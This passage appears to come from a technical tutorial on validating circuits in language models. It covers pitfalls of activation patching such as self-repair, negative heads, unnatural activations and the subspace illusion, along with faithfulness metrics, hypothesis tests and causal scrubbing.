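With three inputs, linear probes could read $s_2$ at all six latent positions with confidence near 1. Liang and Pan then ran an interchange intervention on pairs of prompts with the same last input but different values of $s_2$, copying the state at one position from the source run into the base run. If the copied state controls the answer, the model should give the source run's answer. In a separate experiment, they kept the answer position from attending to all but one of the latent positions and the markers on either side of them.

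| Position | Model gives the source run's answer after the swap | Accuracy if the answer position can read only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent vectors | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent vector 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Marker after the latent vectors | 0% | 4% |

The columns differ because the model passes information from the opening marker to the latent vectors. A swap at the marker therefore reaches all of them, even though the answer position doesn't read the marker itself. A swap at vector 5 can't affect vectors 1 to 4, which come earlier, so the answer position can still read the original value from them. The probes alone would have made all six vectors look equally important.

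The last input reaches the answer by a different route. When Liang and Pan corrupted this input, restoring the latent positions never recovered the right answer, but restoring the answer position after the second layer always did. When they corrupted the second input, restoring the opening marker after the second layer recovered every answer. This suggests that the model completes the first multiplication before it produces any latent vector. On this task, the latent vectors mainly carry a result forward, and the model combines it with the last input at the end.

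The evidence for sequential steps was better with four inputs. The result $s_2$ became readable early in the latent positions and $s_3$ near the end, and patching had its effects at matching places. This happened in most training runs, but in some only $s_3$ became readable.

### When a longer task produces fewer steps

Liang and Pan found that with five or more inputs, usually only the last intermediate result was readable from the latent vectors, or sometimes the last two. Longer chains didn't use more of the vectors for separate results. This was still true with 32 inputs, and giving the model up to 20 latent vectors didn't reliably change it.

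They attribute this to the information lost in multiplication. If $x_t$ is 10, then $10\,s_{t-1} + 1$ has only five possible remainders when divided by 50 (1, 11, 21, 31 and 41), so ten different values of $s_{t-1}$ lead to each result. In general, if $d$ is the greatest common divisor of $x_t$ and the modulus, $d$ different values lead to the same result. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, so about 59% of the steps lose information. The early steps of a long chain therefore often have little influence on the answer, and a model can do well by relying mainly on the last few.

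A prime modulus removes this shortcut because no input shares a factor with it and every step preserves all the information. With a modulus of 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

Liang and Pan tested whether the pattern was specific to arithmetic by building a second task from randomly chosen functions on a small set of states. They varied the share of functions that map different states to the same one, and found the same pattern. In long chains, only the last intermediate result was readable when some functions merged states, and even that was unreadable when none did.

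This is good evidence that a task's structure affects which intermediate results a model represents. It doesn't show how the model gets the last intermediate result when the earlier ones aren't readable. The model might compute them in a form that the probes can't detect. The models were also small and had 2,500 training examples for each sequence length, and Liang and Pan relate the change to how difficult the task is for a given model and training budget.

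### Heads for the steps of a written proof

When a pretrained model writes out its reasoning, the text shows the order of the steps but not how the model chooses each one. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave models worked examples of logical proofs in a symbolic format, with 8 to 18 rules and facts. The examples used breadth-first search to explore the possible conclusions, so the model had to follow a search order as well as the rules of logic.

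Four models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families gave most tokens of a correct proof a high probability. The uncertain tokens mostly involved one of three choices: which premise to use, whether to add another premise, or which rule to apply. Even one such choice can depend on several conditions. A premise must already be proved, fit some rule, and come next in the search order. A depth-first search might require a different premise at the same point.

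Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each kind of choice, then used activation patching and path patching to find the heads involved. They attribute retrieving facts and rules to specialised heads, which make up about 3% of the total. Higher layers mostly combine this information and follow the overall search strategy.

Disabling the circuits greatly reduced performance on two existing sets of logic problems, but only slightly reduced it on the MMLU exam. So the heads matter beyond the artificial prompts used to find them, and disabling them doesn't simply break the model. However, the result doesn't show that each head performs the step assigned to it, since any loss of the ability to retrieve facts and rules would hurt performance on these problems. The models were also far from reliable on the artificial proofs, with Qwen3-8B getting about 65% of the steps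 right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%.

### Arithmetic without ordered steps

A model may not use ordered steps for a task that people solve in steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that pretrained language models do simple arithmetic with a sparse set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and raises the logits of answers that fit the pattern. For 47 + 28, for example, one neuron might raise the logits of answers between 70 and 80 and another those of answers that end in 5, and 75 fits both. An unordered combination of many such rules explained most of the models' accuracy. No neuron in this example holds an intermediate variable such as a carried digit, so a researcher looking for the steps of written addition would be looking for something the model doesn't compute.

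### Sequence, merging and shortcuts compared

| Study | Steps in sequence | Steps merged or in parallel | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Up to five levels of the tree, one per layer | Subpaths at register tokens | Prefer a child that has children |
| *A Implies B*, pretrained models | Rule, then fact, then decision | Some facts go directly to the output in Gemma-2-27B | None reported |
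| *A Implies B*, three-layer model | Identify the chain, then act on it | Truth values and rule looked up separately | None reported |
| Liang and Pan | Two intermediate results, with four inputs | Last input goes directly to the answer | Keep only the last one or two results |

The number of parameters doesn't predict which of these methods a model will use. In both the tree and multiplication tasks, the model works step by step on short problems and changes its method on long ones. In the tree task, the change comes when the problem is too long for the model's number of layers. In the multiplication task, it comes earlier than the number of latent vectors would require, and it depends on how much previous information the model can do without.

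Averages over all problems would hide these changes, as with the variable-binding model of Wu and colleagues. An analyst who suspects a multi-step algorithm should therefore report results separately for each number of steps, including problems that need more steps than the model's layers can carry out.

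## Backup heads, unnatural activations and other sources of false results

Activation patching can also mislead when later components react to a patch, or when the patch puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup name mover heads took over part of their function. This kind of self-repair makes an important head look less important than it is.

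The repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) that later components restore about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the logit difference and has a backup that restores 70% of this, while head B adds 0.4 and has no backup. Ablating A then lowers the logit difference by 0.3, and ablating B lowers it by 0.4. Ranking the heads by ablation effect would put B first, and a cut-off of 0.35 would leave A out of the circuit.

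McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on a single dataset of facts, so 0.7 may not hold for single heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured individual heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in a head's direct effect (DE) on the correct next token with the change in that token's logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

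If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. An analyst therefore can't correct for self-repair by scaling up every ablation effect by the same factor.

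Some of it doesn't involve backup heads at all. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and the remaining contributions grow. For a head with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

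Suppose the logit was 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. The same change in scale matters less for a small logit difference, adding only 0.06 to a difference of 3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

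The result also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens where its direct effect was largest, $S$ exceeded $S'$ on 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Another cause is components that counteract earlier ones. Some MLP neurons erase part of what earlier components write, and they erase less when a head writes less. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small seem to behave similarly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the backup behaviour in the Mary-and-John task to them.

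To detect self-repair, the analyst can compare each head's direct effect with its ablation effect. If the direct effect is large and the ablation effect is small, freezing the later components and the normalisation factor at their original values should restore the missing effect. Unfreezing them in groups then shows which ones compensate. This comparison doesn't work for a head in an early step, which has little direct effect on the answer. For such a head, the analyst can instead measure an internal result, such as how much attention a name mover gives to the correct name.

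### Negative heads

Negative heads, which work against the right answer, can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Suppose the logit difference is 0 with all the heads ablated, the helpful heads add 6, and the negative heads subtract 3. The full model then has a logit difference of 3.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Share of the model's |
|---|---|---|
| All helpful and negative heads | 6 − 3 = 3 | 100% |
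| Two thirds of the helpful contribution, no negative heads | 4 | 133% |
| Half of the helpful contribution, no negative heads | 3 | 100% |

A score of 133% at least shows that something is missing. The last circuit's flaw is harder to detect because the circuit matches the model's logit difference exactly. It would get a perfect score even on a measure that penalises scores above 100%, if that measure used only the logit difference. KL divergence compares the full output distributions, so it may reveal the mismatch.

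The analyst can look for negative heads by noising each head in the full model and listing those where this improves performance. A circuit meant to describe the model's algorithm should include them. Reporting helpful and harmful contributions separately keeps the two from cancelling out. Heimersheim and Nanda describe judging circuits with negative heads as an unsolved problem.

### Activations the model never produces

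A patched run combines activations from different prompts, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and its natural values fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that enough such patches will produce activations outside almost any shape, the exception being a box aligned with the coordinates.

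They also found that three common methods produce unnatural activations. One adds the average difference in activations between two classes of input. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions hold a variable and patches only those.

An unnatural activation is harmless if the later computation doesn't respond to what is unusual about it. If $W$ is the next weight matrix and $v$ is the unnatural part of the activation, then

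$$W(h + v) = Wh \quad \text{whenever} \quad Wv = 0.$$

Similarly, if the later layers use only the sign of a number, raising it from 0.2 to 5 doesn't change the answer. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made, because a change that doesn't affect the answer may still mislead an analyst who wants to know what an intermediate layer computes.

Grant and colleagues construct a harmful case with a network of three units:

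$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers A if the three units sum to more than zero and B otherwise. The patch adds the average difference between the A and B activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
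|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B patched, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B patched, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches change the answer to A, but in case 1 the change comes entirely from $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation. If we only counted changed answers, we would treat both patches as evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

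Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units are active, or moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In this example, checking the units separates the two cases, but moving the activations doesn't, because both become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero. Grant and colleagues also recommend testing a patch in several contexts, since an unnatural activation can have no visible effect in one context and change the answer in another.

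In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that a patch's closeness to natural activations was a poor guide to whether it could be trusted. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could change the answer if a patch activated them. When a patch succeeded, they switched the pathways off to see whether its success depended on them.

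Liu and Chen scored each detection method from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activations scored 0.21 to 0.46. A score below 0.5 means the patches that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. On subject-verb agreement, this distance never scored above 0.62.

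Their alternative reruns the patched model with each neuron after the patch restricted to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. It was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

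In the original models, the test found no successful patch of a whole activation that relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges, which is mildly reassuring for ordinary activation patching. However, the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was unnatural, so its results are little evidence about that kind of failure.

### The subspace illusion

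Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an extra risk of patching a chosen direction inside an activation. The direction can combine a part that carries information but doesn't affect the model's output with a part that can affect the output but is normally dormant.

Suppose an activation in the pointer task has two coordinates, $X$ and $Y$. $X$ is 1 when the answer is 4 and −1 when the answer is 9, but no later component reads $X$. $Y$ is 0 on every normal prompt, but changing it would affect later components. The model carries the answer along a separate route, $R$, which is also 1 or −1, and the logit difference is $R + 2Y$.

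In the base run the answer is 9, so $(X, Y) = (-1, 0)$ and $R = -1$. In the source run $(X, Y) = (1, 0)$. We patch only the diagonal direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(-1, 0) + \big[(2, 0)\cdot d\big]\,d = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

$Y$ is now 1, so the logit difference rises from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, its value in the source run. The diagonal direction appears to hold the variable, even though the model's answer depends on neither coordinate on normal prompts.

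Patching $X$ and $Y$ separately exposes the illusion. Patching $X$ has no effect on the output, and patching $Y$ changes nothing because $Y$ is the same in both runs. Copying the whole activation from the source run also has no effect, because it leaves $Y$ at 0. If a subspace patch works but the full patch fails, the subspace result may be an illusion.

DAS can find such a direction even if the analyst doesn't intend it to, because its training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer. In a reply to Makelov, Lange and Nanda, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how common the problem is in practice.

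Liu and Chen's results partly support each side. When they trained DAS on models with hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the figure was at most 7%. When they barred DAS from the directions that seemed to hold the genuine variable, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the "he" or "she" examples, mostly through the hidden pathways. A successful DAS search is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier route is available.

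These experiments don't show how often such routes exist in ordinary models. In an unmodified 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples even after Liu and Chen excluded the direction it had first found and the activations' main direction of variation. None of the 2,232 successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The simplest explanation is that the genuine information covers more directions than they had excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on subject-verb agreement did rely on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these 49 only candidates for the illusion because they can't confirm which mechanism produced the answers.

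Training DAS with a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of "he" or "she" successes in GPT-2 small that depended on hidden pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%. The penalty didn't fix the search that was barred from the genuine directions, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the more visible kind of pathway.

### Averages over different solutions

A head's average effect can differ from its effect on every individual prompt. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference with one sentence template and subtracts 2 with another, its average effect over equal numbers of each is zero, and a search based on average effects will miss it.

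In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges with each other, though circuits within a group shared many. In one case, a circuit found for promoting plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs when they patched it on another. Franco and colleagues also found distinct clusters of circuits when they traced the Mary-and-John task one prompt at a time.

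Reporting results by template reveals such groups. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since a task can have countless templates. They also infer that the models use redundant algorithms. Little overlap in edges is weak evidence for that, because different edges may carry out the same steps.

### Unstable edge scores

Repeating the search on similar data can also produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

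Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a cut-off can amplify what is left. Suppose two edges have true mean scores of 0.100 and 0.098, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each mean is 0.01, five times the gap between them. If the cut-off keeps only one of these edges in the circuit, the choice between them is close to random.

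Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on datasets resampled from the original prompts, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56, which is about what two circuits of 100 edges have if they share 72. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.80. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found near-zero overlap between template groups, but they compared circuits for single prompts, whereas these circuits came from averages over whole datasets.

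The settings of the search mattered too. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt, the overlap between one variant's circuit and a typical circuit was only 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so error rates can't be used to choose between them. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Some of the instability there may come from circuits that are too small to do the task.

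Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times, reporting the average overlap, and varying the settings and the type of corruption. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

A better estimate can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with gradients of 2 and 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × 1 = 1. CEAP, a method from Wu, Tonin and Cevher, instead multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs there, which gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. In their tests, circuits from different samples often overlapped more with CEAP than with EAP-IG, and otherwise overlapped about as much. CEAP doesn't reduce the variation that occurs because the model uses different edges on different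 prompts.

### Location without function

Even a large and stable effect may show only that information passes through a component, not that the component computes a step. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) gives an example. A docstring describes a Python function, and in the style studied in the paper, it lists the function's arguments in order. If the definition contains "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has covered "load" and "size", the next argument is "files".

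Head 0.5 looked important in almost all the patching experiments, with effects of up to 1.1 on the logit difference. Although it is a duplicate-token head, little of its effect comes from detecting repeated names. Forcing it to attend only to its own position lowered the logit difference by less than 0.1. The head mostly converts each token's embedding into a form that later heads read, so patching it removes the token's identity, which would disrupt almost any algorithm for the task.

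This test works because it removes only the proposed operation, in this case finding an earlier copy of a token, and keeps the information in place, whereas ablating the whole head removes both.

### The docstring circuit as an example of candid reporting

Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to study an algorithm that finds the argument on the previous docstring line, finds the same name in the definition, and returns the name that follows it. A model could also get the right answer by counting lines or ruling out names that have already occurred twice, so they added extra names to the definition to make these shortcuts give wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%, with chance at 17%.

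In the example above, head 1.4 has two roles at different positions. It carries "size" from the docstring to the final position. Together with head 2.0, it also carries "size" through the definition to the position of "files". Heads 3.0 and 3.6 then attend to "files" and copy it to the output.

They tested these four heads and four supporting ones by resample-ablating all the others.

| Heads left to work normally | Accuracy |
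|---|---|
| The eight heads in the circuit | 42% |
| The circuit plus head 1.0 | 48% |
| The circuit plus heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without heads 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The circuit recovers 64% of the full model's accuracy above chance, but only 45% of what the model achieves without the two harmful heads. Heimersheim and Janiak report the lower result, saying at the start that the circuit recovers at most half of the performance.

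They left the three extra heads out of the circuit and listed them as open questions, although adding them would have raised the circuit's accuracy above the full model's. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 seemed to matter only when most other heads were ablated, and none of the three could be fully explained. They also noted that their final test checked only which heads are enough for the task, not the connections between them.

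## Testing a circuit against a proposed algorithm

Heimersheim and Janiak's final test of the docstring circuit checked whether eight heads are enough to do the task. A high score would support the claim that they are, but it wouldn't show that they do it by finding the previous argument, looking it up in the definition and returning the next one. The heads would score just as well if they produced the same outputs by a different procedure, so testing the proposed algorithm requires a separate experiment.

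### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the first claim. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model.

- Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small, so that the circuit does about as well as the model.
- Completeness requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. The two should still match after the analyst removes the same components from both.
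- Minimality requires that, for every component $v$ in the circuit, some set $K$ of the other components makes $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ large. In other words, $v$ must make a difference at least once certain other components are gone.

Suppose a model contains two identical chains of heads, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only $C_1$ is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because if we remove $C_1$ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty but the model still answers correctly through $C_2$. A circuit containing both chains is complete. It is also minimal, because every head becomes essential once the other chain is removed.

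On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, making the circuit 87% faithful. Checking completeness fully is impossible in practice, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. But when they built subsets one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from different groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them. Every head met the minimality test by changing the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total for some choice of $K$, but this is a low bar.

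"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name mover heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so an analyst who measured only faithfulness would have preferred it. But removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

### How the score depends on the ablation

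A faithfulness score also depends on how the analyst removes the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what to replace them with, at which token positions, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same six choices.

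Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by mean-ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in a different way.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's share of the model's logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own positions |
| Resample activations instead of using the mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
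| Compute the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the second name is the answer | Higher than when the first name is the answer |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher than dividing one average by the other |

The last row concerns the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. The second method calculates a percentage for each prompt, here 75% and 500%, and averages them to get 288%. Prompts on which the model has almost no preference can dominate this average, and some of the prompts that Miller and colleagues tested had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. With the original method, the circuit still matched the model only on average, and not on many individual prompts.

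Sentence order also affects the scores of other circuits for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits that edge attribution patching (EAP) found in GPT-2, each with 5% of the edges. A circuit found on sentences whose answer is the first name scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the other order. A circuit found on sentences with the other order scored 0.12 on that order and −0.25 on sentences whose answer is the first name. The scores depended more on the order of the test sentences than on the order of the sentences used to find the circuit.

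Scores far above 100% are also a warning, because a circuit that outperforms its model is probably missing something that works against the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes a circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers lowered the threshold to include more features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

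Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim. If a circuit consists of edges at particular positions, the test should ablate all other edges and positions. Makou and colleagues measured the effect of a looser test, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. On their copying task, the looser test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. In the Mary-and-John circuit, keeping only the selected edges gave the higher score, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

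The type of ablation is harder to choose because it partly defines the task. Mean ablation over Mary-and-John sentences preserves whatever makes the model output a name, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to make the model output a name. Both are valid, but a faithfulness score means little unless the analyst says which one they used.

### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

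A score of 87% doesn't show how good a circuit ought to be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces the score with statistical tests of three ideal properties.

- Equivalence means that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's task score minus the model's, the test allows $|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}| < 0.1$.
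- Independence means that once the analyst knocks out the circuit, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality means that no edge is superfluous. To find out how much a superfluous edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from one of them. An edge of the circuit counts as unnecessary if its removal has too small an effect by comparison.

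They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. Another was the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
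| Induction, small trained model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small trained model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are strict, and a circuit can fail because of a small difference. A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test, while one with huge errors in both directions can pass. A pass in either of the first two columns means only that the data didn't rule the property out, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

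An easier test compared each circuit with random ones. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are clearly not arbitrary subsets of the model. But about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in the Mary-and-John circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

Knocking out the circuit was a poor test of its importance. For both circuits in GPT-2 small, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's. Shi and colleagues attribute this effect to the corrupted prompts rather than the circuits, because it disappeared with zero ablation.

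### Worst-case inputs

A circuit can score well on average and still fail completely on one type of prompt. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts by pairing each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. They ran each circuit on all million pairs and measured the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the circuit's.

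| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Mary-and-John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The Mary-and-John circuit did worst on sentences with romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which included an argument called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. Both patterns suggest that components outside the circuit matter on certain inputs. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

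The Mary-and-John figures probably overstate the problem. In the original dataset, the two prompts in a pair shared the object and the place and differed only in the names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired prompts freely, so "necklace" could replace "drink" everywhere outside the circuit, and nobody had claimed that the circuit carries the object. The KL divergence also covers words other than the two names. Still, the study shows that a circuit can be faithful on average and fail badly on ordinary sentences from the same task.

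Estimating roughly how large the worst failures are doesn't take many prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that with 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile.

### Causal scrubbing

None of these tests checks the steps of an algorithm. To test those steps, the analyst has to state which activation holds each intermediate variable, then work out what effects swapping activations should have.

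Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from an AI safety research organisation, derives all the swaps that should make no difference. A hypothesis in this method has three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a graph of the proposed algorithm, and a mapping from each variable in the algorithm to a node in the model. The test then works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference prompt.
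2. For each component that feeds the output and holds a variable under the hypothesis, draw another prompt on which that variable has the same value.
3. For the components that shouldn't matter, take the activations from a random prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the inputs of each component from step 2, using its new prompt as the reference, until the process reaches the input tokens.
5. Run the model with all these activations, repeat for many reference prompts, and compare the average performance with the normal one.

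If each of the eager algorithm's three steps occupies one layer on the pointer prompt "x = 4, y = 9, a = x, b = y, a =", then position 11 should hold the value of a after layer 2. Its activation can therefore come from any prompt in which a is 4, including the version with both the values and the pointers swapped. Position 18 should hold only the information that the prompt asks about a. All four versions ask about a, so the activation at position 18 can come from any of them. The activations at the digits, positions 3 and 7, should no longer matter and can come from a random version.

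An eager model would still answer 4. A lazy model by then has the name x or y at position 18 and is about to look it up at positions 3 and 7. With a random name and random digits, the lazy model would answer 4 only half the time, the rate expected by chance.

Scrubbing tests the whole hypothesis at once, including the connections the hypothesis leaves out. Brinkmann and colleagues' result on trees is therefore strong evidence, since nearly all of the performance survived such swaps on paths of up to five links. But the method can't reject every false hypothesis. Redwood Research notes that it tests only whether prompts that agree on the variable are interchangeable. If someone claims that position 11 holds the entire prompt so far, only prompts identical up to that point agree, so the swaps change nothing there and the claim passes. A high score is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis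 permits many swaps.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention makes the opposite kind of swap, one that should change the answer in a particular way. The analyst copies the activation $h$ that should hold variable $V$ from a source run into a base run. They then compute what the algorithm would return for the base prompt if $V$ had its value from the source prompt. Interchange accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the model's output matches this prediction:

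$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs, $N$ the network and $A$ the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) provides the theory behind this measure. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as intervening on the matching activations in the network. The match is rarely perfect in practice, and interchange accuracy measures how close it is.

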